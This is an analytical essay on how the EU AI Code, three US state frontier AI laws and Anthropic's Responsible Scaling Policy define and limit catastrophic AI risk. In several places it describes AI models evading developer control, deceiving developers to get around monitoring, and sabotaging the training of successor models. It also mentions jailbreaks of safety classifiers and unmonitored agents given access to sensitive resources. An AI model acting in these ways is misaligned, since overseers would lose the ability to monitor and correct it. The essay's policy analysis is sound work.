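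The main defence of the Code's lack of fixed limits is that nobody knows enough to set them. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective methods for ensuring safety "remains an evolving challenge", and the difficulty of estimating these risks, especially in biology, supports this view. If the EU had set limits in 2025, they could easily have been far too strict for one risk and too lax for another. Companies would also have had an incentive to meet the limits and do no more.

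That is a good reason not to write a probability into the Code, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company. For risks that science can't yet fully assess, the Code also invokes the precautionary principle, which generally favours caution when evidence is missing. A regulator could have set a provisional limit and loosened it as the evidence improved.

The Code sets specific numbers elsewhere. Signatories must protect their models against, among others, a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to 1 million euros. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Those figures are easier to choose because they don't depend on predicting a rare disaster, but a capability tier doesn't depend on that either. The Code could have included one minimum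 tier for each specified risk, such as METR's eight-hour cyber tier, and required certain safeguards above it. The tiers would have needed frequent revision, but they would have made companies comparable from the start.

The Code limits companies' freedom to set their own risk tolerances by requiring their frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the practices that providers generally accept as best. A company with much looser limits than its peers would struggle to meet that description, and the AI Office could notice because it receives the unredacted frameworks. This could gradually make companies' limits more similar, if the AI Office is willing to challenge a company's judgement about acceptable risk and has the staff to do so.

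### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice when setting the fine.

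The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Its new enforcement team had 38 members, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside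 evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies must answer them, but that the Commission can fine a company for not responding only after sending a second request. Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

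None of the safety questions Virkkunen described was about how much risk a company accepts. A new regulator can more easily begin with security and monitoring, because it can check whether a safeguard exists without deciding whether a risk tolerance is too high. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and had not named the companies involved, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

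## Frontier AI laws in US states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. All three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words and set a numerical threshold for deaths or damage. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code sets such a threshold. None of the three laws sets how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to withhold a model. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the main duties in the Illinois law begin a year later.

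### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). After the veto, he convened a working group on frontier AI, and SB 53 seeks to carry out its recommendations. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

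California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

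Only large frontier developers need a framework. Other frontier developers must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Revenue determines which developers count as large, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model as capable as a large company's. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of who is covered, but its review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

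### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition combines a scale of harm with a list of ways the harm could happen. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

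- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the scale and the three routes as four separate items, but the statute requires the scale and one of the routes. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people, the harm would meet the scale requirement but fit none of the routes.

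The law's definition is narrower on cyberattacks than most company frameworks, which mainly address people using models to attack. If a criminal gang directed a model at every step while it helped them shut down a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because humans supervised it, but it would count if the model ran it alone. The law also covers crimes that frameworks rarely mention, such as a model stealing money on its own initiative.

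A model that evades control without hurting anyone meets the definition only if there is a material risk that it will cause harm on the required scale. But if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and in doing so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report a "critical safety incident" even if no one is hurt. This requirement does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

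The law has no category for persuasion. A model that helped a campaign deceive millions of voters would not fit any of the three routes, and the damage to the election would not count as deaths or lost property. The law covers manipulation only when it is part of something else, such as "theft by false pretense" by a model acting alone. Even then, the harm must come from a single incident, a term the statute does not define. If a model cheated 10,000 people out of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but it is unclear whether this would be one incident or 10,000.

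This omission also limits which warnings from employees are protected. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. A warning that a model could swing an election would qualify only if it also reported a breach of the law.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works as a baseline for uplift. A developer can discount information available in a library, but not information available only from a rival's model. In the earlier example, the third company's unprotected model would not excuse Alder for giving out the same information. The baseline can shift if people post a model's answers on ordinary websites.

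### What a large developer has to do

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including how it defines the thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses these capability thresholds. The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company.

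California sets no risk limit of its own in SB 53. The EU Code at least bars a signatory from proceeding unless it has judged the risk acceptable, but SB 53 has no such rule. A developer could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that finding and release the model anyway, provided its own framework allowed this.

The law adds a penalty for companies that fail to follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need a framework, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent, although the damage to a company's reputation from a public lawsuit could hurt it much more. The penalty may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a court can check whether a company kept a promise to stop training at a specific test score,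 but a company risks very little by promising to "consider appropriate measures".

Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Alder could apparently raise a threshold that its model had crossed and release the model the next day. However, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release, which outsiders could compare with the old framework.

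SB 53 is stronger than the EU Code on models that a company uses only internally. The Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market. Under SB 53, large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

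### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as New York originally enacted it in December 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the limit at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that text with California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the three routes and the exclusions. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

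Illinois also adopted California's definition in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The three laws therefore cover the same risks and differ mainly in how the states supervise developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
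| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | 1 million dollars | 1 million, then 3 million for repeats | 1 million, then 3 million for repeats |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people the state can contact, but does not address how dangerous the model is. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter it covers, which might give the state grounds to reject the vaguest frameworks.

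The audit is the biggest addition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither has an equivalent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

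This makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework section, which leaves the choice of thresholds to the company. If Birch followed its framework, it could pass every audit without the auditor considering whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack was acceptable.

### Does a harm figure make the duty clear?

A numerical definition helps a developer decide what to assess. The term "severe risks" in the Seoul commitments is open to wide interpretation, and the EU Code relies on words such as "significantly". With a figure of 50 deaths or injuries, a developer can't dismiss a nerve gas attack on a crowded station as too small to consider, and it doesn't need a catastrophe plan for minor harms such as offensive jokes. Employees, auditors and courts can apply the same figure. Three states share it, so a company can write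 one framework for all of them.

Even on the size of the harm, the statute is only partly clear. The developer still has to forecast whether an attack would kill 40 people or 400. Applying the figure also depends on terms that the statute leaves undefined, such as "expert-level assistance". An evaluator could reasonably take that to mean help at the level of a doctoral student or of a veteran weapons scientist, and a model might meet only one of those standards.

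A more serious objection is that the figure sets a minimum severity for an outcome but not an acceptable probability. The only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". Suppose one developer estimates a 1 in 100 yearly chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, and another estimates a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of one that kills a million. On average, the first risk amounts to 0.6 deaths a year and the second to one. Each developer has foreseen an attack large enough to count, but the statute does not indicate whether either risk is material. Even if both are, it does not indicate whether either developer should hold back its model.

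The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This test could have excluded most of the risks that safety frameworks exist to prevent. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that killed thousands would be alarming, but few people would call the attack probable. The word "material" is vague, but it can cover unlikely disasters.

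Legislators also had a good reason not to set a numerical probability, since estimates for these risks are so weak. But the statutes already define how severe the event must be, so legislators could still have required each large developer to publish one number, the probability it accepts for such an event. A company's risk estimates might be unreliable, but the number would show how much risk it was willing to take, and the public could see that Birch accepts ten times as much as Alder.

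### Federal action

The federal government has no comparable statute. President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to monitor. It also commits the companies to preventing their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, but it does not define these risks or set limits for them.

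Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. Congress had not done so by early December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such pressure can lead states to weaken their laws before a court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending (Broadband Breakfast, *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

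The bill most likely to affect SB 53 and its counterparts is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors or reporting incidents, which make up most of the three state laws. In November, Trahan proposed replacing this ban with a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she had not yet released the full text.

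Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The state laws do not list this danger as a possible cause of catastrophe.

Under a federal minimum, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but definitions of risk are harder. If a state raised its death threshold to 100 but added manipulation to the listed ways a model could cause harm, its law would be weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

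## Anthropic's policies

Anthropic keeps several lists of severe risks, and they don't match. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy regulators, adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed another list for legislation.

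Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It now publishes regular reports that assess the risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

### The four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for weapons and two for dangers that come from the AI itself or from the speed of research.

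A model reaches the threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives no baseline for "significantly", and the EU Code has the same gap.

A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced expert team could use it to design, test and deploy a new agent, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' later releases do not change it.

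The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, so the same model could meet it in Anthropic's research department but not at a customer's help desk. It applies to a model that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. The model must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

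The threshold for automated research and development covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and which could quickly lead to all the other dangers.

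For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
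| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on models' capabilities and propensities, on monitoring and on the level of risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
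| Automated research and development | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for non-novel weapons and misaligned AI, but it has not unconditionally committed to meeting any of them.

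### Doubling the rate of progress

A model reaches Anthropic's automated research threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic takes dramatic acceleration to mean "double the rate of progress".

Anthropic defines this as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In its example, a developer normally increases both computing power and algorithmic efficiency threefold in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up in a single year. An 18-fold scale-up would not qualify, since it equals only about 1.3 years of normal progress. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough either, because doubling the inputs to research does not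 necessarily double its speed.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic revised this test in July 2026 to specify how it applies when AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose a developer used to achieve a ninefold scale-up each year, but a chip shortage would now cut that to threefold. Its AI researchers keep the figure at ninefold. Anthropic counts this as AI doubling the rate of progress compared with a world without it, because a ninefold scale-up equals two threefold ones in a row. But the overall pace is unchanged, so the developer has not crossed the threshold.

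Anthropic's reason is that progress might continue at the same pace if other causes keep slowing it as much as AI speeds it up. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But the developer in the example already depends on AI for half its progress, and its pace could jump once the chip shortage ended. The test for replacing researchers would give no warning unless AI could do the work of all of them.

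Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 the test was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. According to its changelog, Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, and revised the definition again in July. These changes may have improved the definition, but they also mean that Anthropic was still deciding what to measure while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

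### What the policy leaves out

The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for offensive cyber, persuasion, or radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier versions covered all four types of CBRN weapon and listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", though not as a formal category. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and the references to cyber in February 2026 without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer have considered these risks likely to cause a catastrophe.

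Anthropic's policy generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company expressly declines to use the definition in California's SB 53, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A radiological device that killed 60 people would meet that threshold but would probably be too small to count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy.

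This explanation works less well for offensive cyber, whose omission from the policy is difficult to justify on severity alone. A model that finds vulnerabilities could help attackers strike many systems at once, and Anthropic's legislative proposal includes offensive cyber among the risks that could cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm.

Anthropic still restricts the use of its models for hacking through other policies. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes safeguards against uses ranging from developing ransomware to searching for vulnerabilities, and a process for security professionals to apply for access. Through Project Glasswing, it also gave selected partners, and then more than 40 other organisations, access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. But the Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so outsiders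 can't learn from it how capable a model must be before Anthropic restricts it in this way.

### Lists for regulators and lawmakers

The Frontier Compliance Framework fills most of these gaps. Anthropic published it in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. In the announcement, Anthropic listed the risks covered as cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the Transparency Hub also listed harmful manipulation. The EU Code has this category and SB 53 does not, so Anthropic probably included it for the Code.

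The compliance framework uses tiers to evaluate what models can do in these categories, and it sets out how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. It has more legal force than the Responsible Scaling Policy, since California could sue Anthropic for breaking it. That policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as a statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it.

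Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, its proposal for legislation, prioritises four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Anthropic (2026) chose them because the harm would be severe and difficult to reverse, and because frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term. The list omits chemical weapons, although Anthropic's own policy has thresholds for them. The company's priorities for lawmakers have also changed since its 2025 proposed framework for federal legislation, which named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misaligned AI.

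| Risk | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Compliance framework | Proposed legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Offensive cyber | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Not a named category | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No |

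Some variation is reasonable, since a company may have priorities that differ from those in the laws it must follow. But a reader of the Responsible Scaling Policy alone would conclude that Anthropic has no framework for cyberattacks, and a reader of the compliance framework alone could miss the company's threshold for automated research.

The proposal would go further than current US laws. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. One enforcement option would let a government agency fine a developer or block further releases if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's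 found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the developer's safeguards. Anthropic does not define "significant", so the evaluators would in effect have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. If a model's capabilities passed a threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher largely undefined, because it was hard to know what safeguards models several generations away would need.

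Anthropic backed up the levels with a promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic never stated the acceptable level of risk as a probability.

Anthropic had already loosened parts of this system. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, at the level originally set, did not require ASL-3, and it stopped treating that ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer in scale between the models it tested and a threshold. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence.

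The levels had their clearest practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific backgrounds obtain, produce or use CBRN weapons. Claude Opus 4 outperformed its predecessor on tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but added the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

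The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. To build them, Anthropic described three kinds of use: prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. It also offered rewards for finding "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat the safeguards. Biosecurity experts had advised that most of the danger lies in repeated help over a long process, so Anthropic worried less about single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

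To protect the model's weights from theft by criminals and other non-state groups, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise sensitive access. The threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers at first targeted only biological ones.

The decision shows how a company can act on a capability threshold without knowing whether a model has reached it. Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of extra safeguards to avoid the risk of releasing a dangerous model without them. This was practical because Anthropic expected ASL-3 to add only moderate computing costs and affect a narrow range of legitimate requests, whereas a pause would have been far more expensive.

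### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause and stopped specifying safeguards for future safety levels. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe enough, and it does not specify which tests and safeguards the argument should rest on. It still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections.

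In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the old thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. Anthropic had hoped the policy would help it persuade other companies and governments to act when it reached a threshold, but the unclear evidence made this hard.

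Anthropic also cited governments' slow progress on AI safety and their greater emphasis on competitiveness and growth. It added that the higher safety levels might have required protection that no company could achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its strictest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

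These are good reasons to replace fixed lists of safeguards, but they don't all support dropping the pause. In May 2025, the company treated the uncertainty from ambiguous tests as a reason for more protection. Anthropic's main argument against pausing is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument holds only if Anthropic is safer than its rivals and needs to stay at the frontier to do its research. Both may be true, but a company that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge.

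The new policy drops the unconditional wording on pausing. Anthropic now promises to delay development in certain cases that depend on its competitors, and it clarified in April that it remains free to stop in any circumstances.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They point out that the old promise was never as firm as it looked, because the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

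In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think an honest account of the company's constraints is better than a commitment it won't keep. The old system also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

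They nevertheless think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. Admitting to high risk in a report and releasing the model anyway is unlikely to cause the same reaction. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was serious. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they might now weaken their own promises without adding the new reports.

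Some critics object mainly to how Anthropic presented the promise. The exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pause was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct this impression, which gives people a reason to doubt its new commitments too. Others argue that the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. The wording of version 2.2 supports them. Its opening paragraph describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy, and a reader would not expect a footnote to change that.

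Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required subjective judgement. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for dramatic acceleration of AI R&D.

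Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It also added the threshold for misaligned AI, which covers much of the same danger. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas the new one only requires it to describe the risk. Anthropic loosened this requirement just as the old threshold was about to become relevant.

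### The new reports

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must assess the residual risk for each threat and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

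A developer that weighs risks against benefits can accept more risk as its models become more valuable, whereas one that applies a fixed limit has to stop when a model exceeds it, however useful the model is.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, such as launching ambitious research projects on security. By early April, it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Williams and Freund think the roadmap makes progress easier to judge than the old, undefined safety levels did, but they point out that Anthropic sets the goals and assesses its own progress.

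Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, can also request a review.

Anthropic sought outside review before these rules required it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, based its argument about sabotage partly on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and tests of how its models behave. METR reviewed the section on automated research, with access to some non-public information. That section argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support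 this claim. This finding doesn't show that the risk was high, but it does show a weakness in a system built on strong arguments, because the policy let Anthropic decide that its own argument was strong enough even though an expert reviewer disagreed.

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons also rose, though no higher than "low". The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't define "very low" or "low", so it is hard to tell how much more risk the company thinks it is taking.

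The change for weapons followed a failure in the safeguards that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were not running on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. During those eleven months, Anthropic based its estimate of residual risk on protection that was partly missing. Birch made the same kind of mistake in the earlier example, but only a very large safety margin would have made up for Anthropic's.

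Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now thinks he was wrong, because the company revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The problems he discusses include training on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. The public might never have learned of these problems without the report. The disclosures are good evidence that the reports make Anthropic more open, but weaker evidence that they make its models safer, since the company published the problems after they had happened.

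Anthropic has continued to apply its weapons thresholds cautiously. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's testing, it treated the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons as reached, but not the one for novel weapons.

The automated research threshold is becoming the hardest to judge. Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to the company's products and systems. The company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic explained its reasoning less formally for automated research than for misalignment. The post also reports that the capabilities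 of Anthropic's models were growing at an increasing rate, though not fast enough to meet the policy's definition of doubling.

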